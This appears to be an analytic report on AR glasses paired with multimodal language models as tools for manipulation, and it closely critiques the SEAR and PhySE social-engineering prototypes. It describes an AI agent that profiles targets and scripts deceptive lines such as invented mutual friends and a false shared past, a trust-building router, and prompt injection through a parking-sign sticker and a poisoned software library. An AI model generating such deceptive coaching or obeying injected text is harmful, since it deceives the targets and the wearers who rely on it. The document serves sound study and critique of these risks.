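# Augmented reality and multimodal language models as a channel for manipulation and deception

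## What changes when an AI can see and hear a conversation and add to it?

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated sights or sounds to a person's experience of their real surroundings. A multimodal language model takes in images, video or sound as well as text. Companies now combine the two in glasses and headsets. A camera and microphone on the device feed the model, and the wearer receives its answer through a speaker or a display. This combination is called an AR-LLM system (LLM stands for large language model). Researchers often classify it as extended reality (XR), which covers augmented, mixed and virtual reality.

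These systems have many ordinary uses, such as translating a menu or describing a room to someone with poor sight. They can also be used to manipulate people, which means influencing them by deceiving them or getting around their judgement rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. A wearer can secretly get help from the device with what to say in a conversation. The wearer also depends on a company's software for part of what they see and hear. Most warnings about this manipulation rest on argument, some on demonstrations with real devices, and very few on measured effects on people.

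### From question to answer

*Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 95 papers on XR devices that use language models and describes how such systems generally work. For example, when a wearer stops at a confusing parking sign and asks what it means, the microphone records the question and the camera takes a picture. Some devices add readings from motion sensors, a location receiver or an eye tracker. Software then turns the speech into text, and may run a separate recognition model that labels the objects in the picture and locates them.

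The device next sends a query to a language model, typically at a remote service such as OpenAI's or Meta's. The query contains the wearer's words and often the image and a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). The device then speaks the model's reply or overlays it on the wearer's view as text, an image or a virtual object. Some systems use one model, while others chain several so that one describes the scene and another writes the reply. In a chain, a mistake at an early step can carry through to the reply.

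Consumer glasses leave much of this work to a phone. Brown (2026), in *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, reported after a half-hour session with the glasses that the frames barely process images and send raw camera data to the wearer's phone. Keverenge (2026), in *Samsung’s first Android XR smart glasses finally have a launch window*, described the same reliance on the phone for heavier AI processing.

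Speed matters because an answer is of little use once the conversation has moved on. Google launched a new voice model, Gemini 4 Live, on December 2, 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (Levytam, 2026) reports that it starts speaking within 0.39 seconds in Google's own tests. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) puts the improvement in response time at more than threefold. These figures are for the model, and glasses that relay through a phone will presumably be slower. The figures also don't show whether a wearer can listen to a suggestion while keeping up their end of a conversation.

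### Assistants that wait and assistants that speak up

Most assistants query the model only when the wearer makes a request, using a phrase such as "Hey Meta". Zhang and colleagues call this reactive triggering. Under proactive triggering, the software queries the model in the background, at intervals or whenever a new object comes into view, and offers help without being asked. Their table of existing systems lists 17 reactive systems and seven proactive ones. The reactive systems include commercial products. Their example of a proactive system is XR-Objects, a prototype that attaches labels to real things.

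Google's glasses use the camera only when the user tells them to. When Brown held up an object and asked Gemini, Google's assistant, what it was, Gemini replied that it did not know what Brown was looking at. Google's staff explained that the request had to include an instruction to look.

When a wearer has to speak a command to get help from an AI assistant, they deliberately choose to involve it, and the command gives the person they are talking to a clue that a machine is involved. If the assistant offers help unasked, that clue to possible deception is gone, and the software's designers decide when the help comes.

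### Annotating the view and altering it

Glasses can annotate the view, for example by displaying a street name on the lens, and the wearer knows that the text lies on top of the scene. A headset can go further and make a virtual vase appear to stand on a real table and stay there as the wearer walks around it. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) reserves the term "true" augmented reality for experiences in which the brain combines real and virtual things into a single model of its surroundings.

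According to Rosenberg, the deciding factor is distal attribution, the mind's treatment of a sensation as a property of the outside world. His example is a hiker whose walking stick sinks into mud one step ahead. The hiker adjusts their stride for soft ground, though only the stick touched their hand. The brain could have concluded that the stick had gone soft, but it attributed the sensation to the ground at the far end.

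The process can also fail or produce a false perception. When a film of people in a room is projected on a wall, no one believes that the room continues through the wall. In a car wash, Rosenberg often feels his parked car roll forward as the brushes pass the windows. He sees movement that his sense of balance does not detect, and his memories of driving lead him to the wrong conclusion.

Rosenberg argues that a virtual object needs consistency more than fidelity to seem real. It must stay in the right place in three dimensions, respond naturally when the wearer handles it, interact believably with real objects, and keep sight, sound and touch synchronized. A dimly lit room feels as real as a bright one, even though the person in it can barely make out the furniture, but it would stop feeling real at once if their leg passed through a table. Crude graphics that behave consistently can therefore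 seem more real than detailed graphics that don't.

The walking stick, the car wash and the dark room are illustrations without measurements. Rosenberg does cite laboratory work from the Virtual Fixtures project at the US Air Force Research Laboratory between 1991 and 1994, in which a delay of as little as 70 milliseconds between the senses could stop people accepting interactive virtual objects as part of a real environment. That finding shows what breaks the illusion, but not that people who know they are wearing a headset will mistake a virtual object for a real one, let alone act differently because of it. It also concerns how objects are drawn and tracked, so a language model that takes 0.39 seconds to begin a reply can still supply the words for a virtual character whose body the headset keeps aligned with the room.

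Rosenberg still predicts that the models will strengthen the effect. He argues that content will produce fewer mismatches if it adapts to changes in the surroundings, and that people will more readily accept a simulated character as a participant if it responds to what they are seeing and hearing.

### What people can buy in late 2026

Headsets come closest to Rosenberg's "true" augmented reality. He names the Apple Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3 as the consumer devices that met this standard, since both use depth sensors and cameras to map a room and pin virtual objects to its surfaces. Developers can also connect the Quest 3 to a language model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, built one of their tests on QuestCameraKit, a March 2025 software package that gives applications access to the headset's camera view.

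Headset sales, however, are shrinking. Ubrani and Llamas (2026), analysts at the research firm IDC, reported that shipments of Meta's Quest range fell 42.3% year on year. Counterpoint Research, another research firm, found that virtual reality headsets were down 17% in the first quarter of 2026 (ICTbusiness, *Intelligent Eyewear Market Grew 83 Percent in 1Q26*).

Growth is in glasses, and overwhelmingly in glasses without a display. *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) reports Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026. Shipments of AI glasses rose 263% from a year earlier, and 96% of them had no display. Meta made 94% of the glasses without a display. Shipments of glasses with an AR display grew faster, by 449%, but from a small base. The Chinese maker Rokid accounted for 41% of those shipments and Meta for 37%. The absolute numbers available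 are mainly forecasts. IDC (2026) expected about 13.6 million pairs without a display to ship in 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expected more than 15 million AI glasses.

Meta's smart glasses now range from audio models without a camera, through several with a camera and an assistant, to the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a screen in the lens and a control wristband (Digital Matters, *What Are Meta Smart Glasses?*, 2026). Prices have come down, and Meta began a wider push in June with an own-brand line at $299 (PYMNTS, *Meta and EssilorLuxottica Bet on $299 Smart Glasses*, 2026). In *I've used Meta Ray-Ban Display for a year, and I like them*, Sutrich (2026) praised the display model's hardware but complained that there was not enough to do with it.

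Google and Samsung are entering the market with audio glasses. Mehta (2026), in *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*, reports that they go on sale on December 10, starting at $395, in the United States and South Korea only. The glasses weigh about 41 grams and have a claimed battery life of nine hours. They have a 12-megapixel camera, several microphones, speakers in the stems and a light that signals recording. A version with a display has no firm launch date.

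The makers' descriptions show how much of a conversation such glasses already handle. Google's announcement, *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, 2026), promises answers about whatever the wearer is looking at, directions based on where they stand and which way they face, and live translation of other people's speech. The microphones have to listen for a wake phrase, but that doesn't require passing every word to a model. Translation comes closer, because the assistant has to process what the other person says for as long as the feature runs. Meta's agent, Muse, also offers consumers real-time voice conversations and video chats, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026) in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*.

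### What the glasses still lack

Threat scenarios tend to assume more than this. Rosenberg describes an assistant that takes in everything the wearer sees and hears, in real time and all day. Meta reportedly wants an always-on camera in its glasses. In July 2026, *Now Meta wants its glasses camera to be "always-on"* (O'Boyle, 2026) described the plan as an ambition, and TechRadar's *Meta's super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* described the product as unfinished.

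Another common assumption is that the AI can recognise strangers by their faces. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that WIRED found code in Meta's companion app for a feature, internally called NameTag, that appeared to identify people in the camera's view. Meta had not switched it on and said it was still exploring the technology. Google restricts real-time facial recognition on its glasses, according to Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026).

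Rosenberg's scenarios also use gaze, pupil size, breathing and blood pressure to gauge a person's reactions. The hardware Brown lists for Google's glasses includes nothing designed to measure these. The virtual people and products Rosenberg imagines passing for real ones also need the tracking and rendering of a headset, whereas a small screen in a lens only adds annotations. None of these gaps looks permanent, and a determined wearer could close some of them with other software, but a claim about what "AI glasses" can do to people in 2026 should not assume they are already closed.

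### What is new compared with a chatbot or a phone

A phone also has a camera, a microphone and access to the same models, so some of what augmented reality changes is convenience, but four changes go beyond that.

Chatbot users choose what to type, but a model in augmented reality glasses receives whatever the camera captures, including a name badge, a family photograph on the desk and the person across the table, who has not agreed to share anything.

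An AI can also help while the conversation is still going on. A suggestion in the ear can shape the user's next sentence, whereas a fact looked up after a meeting comes too late to use in it. The other person gets no pause in which to check what the user says.

Glasses also make an AI's help easier to conceal than a phone does, since other people can see when someone consults a phone mid-conversation. Izadi advertises "private over-ear speakers", and the frames look much like ordinary eyewear. The recording light offers bystanders limited protection. Horne notes that some wearers of Meta's glasses found they could cover it once recording had begun, and even an uncovered light doesn't show that a voice is telling the wearer what to say.

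Finally, the device can change what its wearer perceives, through sound as well as images. For example, Google's audio glasses can play a translation of the other person's words in a synthetic voice that matches the speaker's tone and pitch. A wearer who does not know the language cannot independently check whether the translation is right.

### Who deceives whom

Who these abilities serve depends on who controls the system. The three parties that matter are the wearer, the provider (the company that runs the device, its assistant or its advertising), and an outsider who tampers with what the assistant sees or shows. The target is whoever one of them is trying to deceive or influence.

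The person wearing AR glasses may be the deceiver. For example, a salesman at a trade fair might look at a buyer's name badge, and the assistant in his glasses finds an old interview in which she talked about her rowing club. It suggests in his ear that he bring up rowing. He has never rowed, but he says he did at university, and she warms to him. The buyer owns no device, has no settings to change and may never learn that the glasses were involved. Researchers have built a prototype, SEAR, to support this kind of approach for social engineering, which means getting people to reveal information or take a harmful action by winning their trust or exploiting their habits.

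When the provider is in control, the target is its own customer. Samsung promotes personalised suggestions on its glasses, such as a coffee shop along the wearer's walking route. As a hypothetical example, not a description of what Samsung does, a company could take payment from a coffee chain and have the assistant recommend it simply as the best coffee nearby. If the assistant clearly said the chain had paid, the suggestion would be ordinary advertising, which the wearer could discount. Rosenberg's larger concern, which he calls the AI Manipulation Problem, is a system that watches how the wearer reacts and keeps adjusting its approach until it works.

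An outsider can deceive the wearer even when the provider is honest. For example, someone could put a sticker beside a parking sign with text telling any AI model to answer that parking is free. If the model follows the sticker's text, the assistant passes on the false answer and the wearer gets a fine. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for planting text or images so that a model treats them as instructions. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated attacks on four XR systems, assuming an attacker who hides code in a software library that an unsuspecting developer then adds to an application.

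The rowing club, coffee and parking sign examples need only a voice, so the glasses without displays that make up nearly all current sales could in principle deliver all three. The salesman faces the most awkward obstacle, because on Google's glasses he would have to ask the assistant, out loud and in front of the buyer, to look at her badge.

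## How could a wearer use the glasses to deceive the person they are talking to?

The salesman in the trade-fair example needs his glasses to recognise the buyer, find something useful about her and tell him what to say while she is still standing there. In *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering*, Bi, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built to do this, called SEAR (Social Engineering Augmented Reality). They tested it with 60 volunteers, who took turns as wearer and target. An earlier version of their paper (2025) describes the settings as controlled simulations of places such as coffee shops and networking events. The study therefore demonstrates SEAR on a real device, but it is not evidence that anyone has committed fraud with one.

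### The attack SEAR assumes

An attacker wearing AR glasses strikes up a conversation with a target who isn't wearing them, and uses the AI's suggestions to win the target's trust. The attacker later exploits that trust, for example through a phone call, a text message or an email with a malicious link. The target remembers a pleasant person, so the usual advice about messages from strangers no longer seems to apply. Bi and colleagues built and tested only the face-to-face part. For the rest, they used a questionnaire to ask their volunteers whether they would open a link or take a call.

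The researchers assume that the wearer can record the target's face, voice and surroundings, and that the manufacturer does nothing to prevent it, such as blurring faces in real time. No AR product they tested had such protection. They also assume that people can let their guard down when they are mentally overloaded, when someone seems to have authority, or when they feel they owe a favour.

A more demanding assumption is that the wearer can get the target's personal information, for example from a LinkedIn page. The experiment made this easy. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *SEAR*, a companion paper on the study's data, that they collected the volunteers' web pages and social media with their consent and sorted the material into records with photographs, interests and work history. The glasses apparently only had to match a face against people already on file, which resembles an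 attack on someone the wearer has picked in advance. The experiment doesn't show that SEAR can identify a stranger who walks into a café, and the published results don't include how often it matched the right person.

### From a face to a line of conversation

SEAR first turns the scene into a compact description. Software on the glasses detects facial expressions, gestures and nearby objects, transcribes the speech, and separates the wearer's voice from the target's. It also infers the likely setting from the objects. For example, several tables and computers suggest a meeting room. The glasses send this description to a server instead of streaming all the raw video.

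The server then builds a profile of the target using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up stored material and bases its answer on it. Before the meeting, the system converts the target's posts, pictures and videos into written descriptions and files them under that person. When the target comes into view, the system finds the file and summarises it, favouring hobbies and weaknesses over age and gender.

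Finally, a software agent suggests what to say. It picks a strategy that suits the target's profile, typically an opening, friendly conversation and then an attempt to gain trust. It writes one stage at a time and waits for the target's reply before writing the next.

In the paper's worked example, the target is Jonny, who has just graduated from Carnegie Mellon University and likes video games. The agent suggests that the wearer congratulate him on his degree, then say that friends mentioned his interest in games and ask whether he plays a particular one. The wearer then claims to have graduated from the same university a few years earlier and proposes that they play together.

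Most of this is ordinary small talk, but some of the details are deceptive. The wearer invents the friends to hide the lookup, and the shared past is also false unless the wearer really studied at Carnegie Mellon. Jonny mistakes someone who has looked him up for someone from his own circle.

A wearer could attempt the same thing with glasses connected directly to a general multimodal model, but Bi and colleagues expected this simpler setup to work poorly. Sending continuous video to the model is expensive and slows its response. In a group, the model may attribute one person's information to another. It also tends to produce profiles full of names, ages and genders, which take up the small display and make it harder to spot the one interest that would help the wearer.

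The paper also argues that simpler agents would handle Jonny badly. One asks him how his week was. Another reasons step by step but offers only a vague remark about a gaming convention. A third looks up his interests and immediately invites him to play a specific game, which the paper treats as too abrupt. These examples are constructed, and the experiments don't test each problem separately. Participants rated their experience of the full system 4.73 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for glasses with a model alone, but these ratings don't measure trust or compliance.

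### What PhySE changed

*PhySE* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) is a successor to SEAR by a partly overlapping team. They wanted to shorten SEAR's long wait for a profile and replace its fixed sequence of stages.

To save time, they trained a model to produce a profile directly from the camera's pictures, with no lookup during the conversation. The training data paired images of people with descriptions of their background. Training moved the model's internal representation of each image closer to that of the matching description and further from those of the others. The model could then write a summary of a person as soon as they came into the camera's view.

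The research is still necessary, but it has to happen earlier. A model can't tell a stranger's employment history from their face, so either its training data included facts about that person or it has to guess from visible clues such as a badge or clothing. A wrong guess could be worse than no profile, because a wearer who congratulates someone on a prize they never won will arouse suspicion. Yu and colleagues measured how fast the profiles arrived but did not report how often they were correct.

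PhySE also has a router, a language model that chooses a type of suggestion at each turn. One type builds rapport through shared interests and attentive listening. Another builds credibility by mentioning a relevant role or institution. A third makes a request, starting with something small. The router bases its choice on the profile, the setting, the last few exchanges and signs of interest or hesitation. If the target seems suspicious, it can return to rapport or suggest a way to leave the conversation. The wearer speaks each suggestion as written or rephrases it.

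Yu and colleagues express the idea behind the router as an equation for the target's trust:

$$T_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,T_t + \lambda\, g(x_t, a_t) - \beta r_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $T_t$ is trust at turn $t$. The term $g(x_t, a_t)$ estimates the trust gained in that turn, given the target's response $x_t$ and the type of suggestion $a_t$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the new turn relative to the trust already built. The model subtracts a suspicion penalty, $r_t$, weighted by $\beta$. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is random noise.

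As an example with invented numbers, suppose trust is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.2, $\beta$ is 0.5 and a friendly turn has a value of 2. Without suspicion, trust rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If the same turn also raises one unit of suspicion, trust falls to 0.7. In this model, repeated friendly turns that raise no suspicion move trust towards 2 in smaller and smaller steps, but never past it.

A second equation gives the probability that the target agrees to a request:

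$$\Pr(y_t = 1) = \sigma(\alpha T_t - \gamma d_t + \eta^{\top} z_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. Trust raises the probability, and the difficulty of the request, $d_t$, lowers it. $z_t$ covers other influences such as time pressure, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are weights. Under this equation, the router should hold back a difficult request until trust has passed some threshold.

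Yu and colleagues report no estimated values for these parameters, including the threshold, and do not check whether the trust their equation predicts matches the trust participants reported. The router relies on a language model's judgement of how receptive or suspicious the target seems. The equations set out the designers' theory of persuasion and do not measure how trust grows.

### The same parts in a social aid

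Little of this design is specific to fraud. *SocialMind* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already used the same model of glasses to help people who find social situations awkward. Its software reads facial expressions, gestures and the distance between two people, then displays brief advice and an example sentence. In one simulated conversation, it advises a conference visitor to step back a little from a professor and bring up a shared research interest.

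People seem to want such help, though more for themselves than for the person they are talking to. In a survey of 60 people, 70% thought live suggestions would be useful. When 20 people tried the glasses, about 95% were willing to use them in real conversations, but only around 80% were willing to talk to someone else using them. The paper's headline figure, a 38.3% gain in engagement over competing systems, is weaker evidence because language models simulated the conversations and another model scored them.

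SocialMind takes its notes on a person from that person's earlier conversations with the wearer. Yang and colleagues explicitly rule out using face recognition to search someone's social media. SEAR adds that search and a plan for gaining the person's trust, but its sensing and coaching are much like SocialMind's. A defence that blocked live conversation help would therefore block SocialMind too. *UNSEEN (2026)* instead proposes controls at several points, including identification and profiling.

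Méndez and Satkowski (2025) describe another benign version in *ARbiter*, which they had not built. The glasses would show a menu of things to say, an idea borrowed from video games, with a percentage for how likely each option is to have the effect the user wants. They suggest this could help people with autism, language learners or someone preparing for an interview. They also worry about false information, malicious use and AI that ends up dictating conversations.

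In some uses of ARbiter, such as mediating a dispute, everyone present could see the hints. That would defeat SEAR's purpose, because if Jonny could read the suggestion to mention his friends, he would know the friends were made up.

### Can a suggestion arrive in time?

Both SEAR and PhySE ran their models on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. The two papers report these delays:

| System and task | Fastest | Average | 90% finished within | Slowest |
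|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SEAR, profile | 30.2 s | 43.3 s | 52.7 s | 54.9 s |
| SEAR, suggestion | 1.0 s | 2.8 s | 4.0 s | 10.6 s |
| PhySE, profile | 4.6 s | 10.5 s | 19.7 s | 20.6 s |
| PhySE, suggestion | 4.8 s | 5.8 s | 6.1 s | 6.3 s |

In 2009, Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in conversations in ten languages and found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds. The average suggestion takes 14 times as long from SEAR and 29 times as long from PhySE. Yang and colleagues note that people manage such short gaps because they start preparing a reply before the other person has finished.

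The wearer also needs time to read the suggestion. Yang and colleagues use a reading speed of 200 words a minute, at which a 20-word suggestion adds another six seconds. Some of their participants said they would need training to balance their own thinking with the text on the glasses. These comments are the closest the studies come to testing whether someone can follow a prompt while keeping up a conversation, and they come from willing users who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

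Bi and colleagues answer that SEAR needs a profile only once per conversation, so the wearer can see the target, wait a minute and then approach. Even the slowest profile in their table would be ready by then. This is plausible at a crowded reception, where the wearer can look at someone from across the room. It works less well if the target speaks first or a colleague introduces the two. The camera also needs a usable view of the face from a distance.

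The researchers argue that the shorter wait for each suggestion is hidden by pauses, gestures and the target's own speech. Only one participant noticed that the delay made the conversation slightly unnatural, but volunteers in a study have little reason to watch for pauses.

The software can also start working before the other person finishes speaking. SocialMind sends unfinished sentences to its model every two seconds, offers a provisional suggestion and revises it once the speaker stops. Its model took 2.8 seconds on average, the same as SEAR's, yet more than 90% of the 20 people who wore the glasses found the delay acceptable. That figure does not include the people waiting for them to answer.

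A delay matters more when the wearer has to answer a direct question than when the system suggests a topic, such as video games, that can wait for the next lull. If the wearer claims to have studied at Carnegie Mellon and Jonny asks who taught them, a real graduate would answer almost at once. The invented connection wins trust, but it also leads to the questions that the system is least able to answer in time.

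PhySE's speed advantage over SEAR is also less clear than its shorter profile time suggests. It saves 32.8 seconds at the start but takes 3 seconds longer per suggestion on average, so the added delay outweighs the initial saving after 11 suggestions. PhySE's quickest suggestion took 4.8 seconds, while 90% of SEAR's took 4 seconds or less. Yu and colleagues argue that PhySE's steadier delay is easier to fit into a conversation, which may be true, but they didn't test it separately. Their SEAR figures also match the earlier paper's to the decimal, which suggests that they reused those figures instead of timing the two systems side by side.

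PhySE's faster profiling helps little if the wearer can watch the target for a minute first. It helps most in unplanned meetings, when the wearer is also least likely to have collected information in advance.

None of these delays is permanent. Gemini 4 Live already starts speaking much sooner, though replying aloud is simpler than identifying someone and planning what to say to them. Faster models would remove much of the computing time, but the wearer would still have the strain of listening while talking.

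### Identification and coaching outside these experiments

SEAR's volunteers made it easy to find out who they were, but two students had already publicly shown how to identify strangers. In October 2024, Forbes reported that they had used Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, passing the camera's video to face-search software to get from a face to a name and then to other personal details. Bi and colleagues cite the report as a sign of the danger. The demonstration showed that ordinary camera glasses could supply the pictures for such a search, whether or not the law allows it. It did not test whether knowing those details makes a stranger easier to deceive.

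People have also used glasses to receive answers secretly. The clearest case is a 2026 High Court dispute in London over the ownership of a company called Oneta. According to Legal Futures' *High Court*, the judge found that one of the claimants received answers through smart glasses connected to his phone while giving evidence.

The witness was caught on the first day of the trial. The opposing lawyer grew suspicious of the long pauses before his answers, according to Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026). The training company Bond Solon describes how people in court also heard electronic interference near the witness box, and how a voice started coming from his phone when he took the glasses off. He denied using the glasses to get help and said his calls had been to a taxi driver. The judge didn't believe him and rejected all his evidence,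 according to HSF Kramer's *witness coaching when tech meets testimony* (2026).

These accounts mention phone calls and a voice but no language model, so a person may well have supplied the answers. The case is still relevant to the timing problem. The witness spoke through an interpreter, which should have given him extra time to listen, but his pauses still gave him away. This shows how quickly Bi and colleagues' claim that small delays can pass unnoticed can fail once the listener has a reason to be suspicious. It doesn't disprove the claim, because a cross-examining lawyer pays closer attention to hesitation than someone chatting at a reception.

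Most of the other reported cases involve exams. Liu describes students turning to the glasses under pressure for high grades (*AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*, 2026). TechNews reports that South Korea caught its first two people cheating with AI glasses in an English test in May 2026 (*AI 眼鏡掀全球「智慧作弊潮」，常春藤名校、台大都淪陷*, 2026). Dunya News reports that invigilators in Guangzhou, China, caught a student after noticing a green light in the lens (*AI smart glasses cheating attempt foiled during university exam in China*, 2026). England's exams regulator has warned that smart glasses could be the next wave of cheating (The News International, *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns*, 2026).

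An exam is a much easier setting for the technology than a conversation, because the question stays on the page and nobody expects a reply within a second. A student who cheats this way deceives the examiner about who did the work, but doesn't need to profile the examiner or win their trust.

The documented cases show that people will wear such glasses to pass off someone else's answers as their own, and that some of them get caught. Neither the students nor the High Court witness befriended someone with an AI's help and later defrauded them, which is the scenario SEAR models. The SEAR and PhySE papers don't describe a real crime of that kind either.

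## Did the AI's help make people trust the wearer more?

People who talked to someone using SEAR said they trusted that person more afterwards, and nearly all said they would open a photo link from them. Bi and colleagues present this as evidence that the system wins trust. However, they report these answers only for conversations in which the attacker had SEAR's full help. Without answers from people who talked to an unaided partner, the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a friendly chat.

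### What the volunteers did

The 60 volunteers, 28 men and 32 women, took turns as attacker and target. They were between 23 and 62 years old, with an average age of 34.

The attacker had a different level of help in each of four settings. In the basic one, the attacker used no technology. In the second, the glasses supplied only cues about the surroundings. In the third, a multimodal model also interpreted the target's face, voice and surroundings. The fourth used the full SEAR system, in which an agent also suggested what to say.

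The targets then answered a questionnaire, according to Yu and colleagues' paper on the dataset. One part asked them to rate their experience of each setting from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.03 for the unaided conversation, 3.33 for the glasses alone, 4.13 for the glasses with a model and 4.73 for full SEAR.

Yu and colleagues later published the full spread of these ratings when they compared SEAR with PhySE. Of the 60 people, 46 gave SEAR the top mark and nobody rated it below 3, while 27 rated the unaided conversation 1 or 2. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide in a group this size. But someone can enjoy a conversation without trusting the other person.

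The scores also don't isolate what the glasses contribute. The biggest increase, 0.8 points, comes when the model is added. In this simpler setup, as Bi and colleagues describe it, the model also looks up personal information about the target, so the attacker gains facts as well as technology. In a sample conversation from the dataset, the attacker asks a target named William about an award he won in a basketball match. Anyone who had read William's social media beforehand could have asked the same question. To measure how much live help adds, the researchers would have needed another setting in which the attacker studied the target's profile first and then talked without any device.

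### How much did trust rise?

Six further questions asked what the target would do if the attacker got in touch, and how much they trusted the attacker before and after the conversation. Bi and colleagues' chart gives the following percentages, where 5 is the most willing or trusting answer:

| Question | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open a shared photo link | 40.0 | 53.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
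| Add the person on a social app | 43.3 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a text message | 45.0 | 46.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Answer a phone call | 35.0 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Trust before the conversation | 26.7 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Trust after the conversation | 36.7 | 56.7 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0 |

If answers of 4 and 5 count as willing, 93.3% would open the link, the same share would add the person, 91.7% would open the message and 85% would take the call. If those answers also count as trust, the share who trusted the attacker rose from 55% (33 people) to about 93% (56 people). The average trust rating rose from about 3.3 to 4.3.

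Most of this change happened at the low end of the scale. Before the conversation, 21 people gave a trust rating of 1 or 2, and afterwards only one did. The number giving the top rating grew much less, from 16 to 22. SEAR's users seem to have left their targets fairly trusting, but only a minority trusted them completely.

In their text, Bi and colleagues instead write that only 26.7% of people reported strong trust beforehand and that 76.7% gave a rating of 4 or 5 afterwards. These figures don't show that trust almost tripled, because the first counts only ratings of 5, while the second is supposed to include 4s as well. The second figure also contradicts the chart, where 4s and 5s add up to about 93%. It equals the share of people who gave SEAR the top mark for experience, so someone may have copied it from there by mistake.

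In the dataset paper, Yu and colleagues give the 76.7% yet another meaning, as the share of people who reported more trust after the conversation. This is impossible, because the chart shows that 26.7% had already given the top rating before the conversation, so at most 73.3% could have reported an increase.

The experience ratings contain similar errors. In their text, Bi and colleagues say that 25% of ratings of the unaided conversation were neutral or negative and call this a majority, but the full distribution of ratings shows 70%. The dataset paper reports that 46.7% of people rated the glasses with a model "very good" and 33.3% "fairly good". The PhySE paper has these two figures the other way round, and only that version produces the published average of 4.13. These errors don't change the overall direction of the results, but they are a reason to rely on the charts and tables more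 than on the text.

### When and how they asked about trust

The researchers asked both trust questions after the conversation. The "before" rating is therefore the target's memory of how much they had trusted the attacker, and the conversation could have changed that memory. A target who had just warmed to the attacker may remember having been more guarded at first than they were. Asking the first question before the two met would have avoided this.

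Another problem is that the conference paper and the dataset paper both give identical wording for the "before" and "after" questions: "How much do you trust the person before you have the conversation?" This is probably a copying mistake in the papers, because the volunteers answered the two questions very differently. If they did see the same question twice, they had to guess what the second one meant.

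Trust was surprisingly high at the start, with more than half of the targets rating it at 4 or 5 before they had talked to the attacker. They may have trusted anyone the researchers had recruited, or the pairs may already have known each other. The papers don't specify whether they were strangers. In the sample conversation, the attacker greets William by name in a library and chats about final exams, as a classmate might. A stranger who approaches someone in a café would probably start with less trust, which leaves more to gain but also makes it harder to start a conversation.

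### Would an ordinary chat have done the same?

Trust often grows when two people have a pleasant conversation, with or without AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment on romance scams that compared human and AI partners. The human partner raised participants' trust modestly above the level they normally felt towards other people, and the language model raised it further. Readers can therefore see how much trust grew without AI, which they can't see from SEAR's results.

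Suppose trust in an unaided attacker had also started at 3.3 and risen to 4.0. SEAR's help would then account for only 0.3 of the one-point increase. If trust in the unaided attacker had stayed at 3.3, SEAR's help would account for the whole increase. The published results are consistent with either case.

The experience scores somewhat support the second possibility. Nearly half of the targets rated the unaided conversation as bad or very bad, and people who disliked a conversation seem less likely to trust their partner afterward. But this infers trust from a question about experience. The questionnaire also asked targets whether they would have taken up the conversation without AR. Their answers averaged 4.13 out of 5, so most apparently thought they would have.

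The willingness figures have the same gap. After a friendly conversation, a person might well add another volunteer on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app the questionnaire gives as an example. SEAR's 93.3% would be a modest increase if 80% of people would do so after an unaided chat, but an alarming one if only 20% would.

### What people said they would do

In the study, 93.3% of people said they would open a link. The dataset paper's abstract lists this among the key findings as "93.3% phishing link clicks", but the study recorded no clicks, and no target received a suspicious link, message or call.

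The questions were also milder than the conclusions. Bi and colleagues asked about "shared photo links from the person", text messages and phone calls, but they report the answers as being about email phishing, "unsolicited SMS" and "unexpected calls". Nothing in the questions suggested that the link might be malicious or the contact unexpected. Opening a photo from someone you have just met is normal and usually harmless.

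The volunteers also had good reason to feel safe, because they were answering about another participant in an ethics-approved study and the researchers knew who everyone was. A fraudster would eventually have to ask for something that costs the target money or exposes a password, and the questionnaire included no such request.

The answers still have some value, because many scams need the target to pick up the phone or open a message first, and targets were very open to that first contact. A follow-up study could send each target a harmless test link a week later from an unfamiliar account that used the attacker's name. Counting the clicks after both aided and unaided conversations would measure the effect that the current figures only suggest.

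### What the volunteers knew

The volunteers almost certainly knew that an AI was involved, unlike the target in the attack that SEAR is meant to model. The experience questions in the conference paper refer to the settings by letter, which could mean that the researchers tried to hide which was which, but in the dataset paper the same question reads "How is your experience with SEAR?" Both versions of the questionnaire also include "With AR, do you feel more relaxed?" and a question about whether SEAR added depth to the conversation. A target can't sensibly answer those questions without knowing what the other person was wearing.

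The design would have made secrecy difficult in any case. Volunteers took turns as attacker, so many of the targets would already have used the glasses themselves. The volunteers had also agreed to let the researchers collect material from their web pages and social media, so they could guess why a stranger might know about their hobbies.

This knowledge could have affected the results in either direction. People who know that researchers are testing an impressive new system often rate it generously, especially if they can tell which version is supposed to be best. But a target who knows that their partner is reading prompts has more reason to doubt the partner's sincerity than a real target would. We can't tell from the study which effect was stronger.

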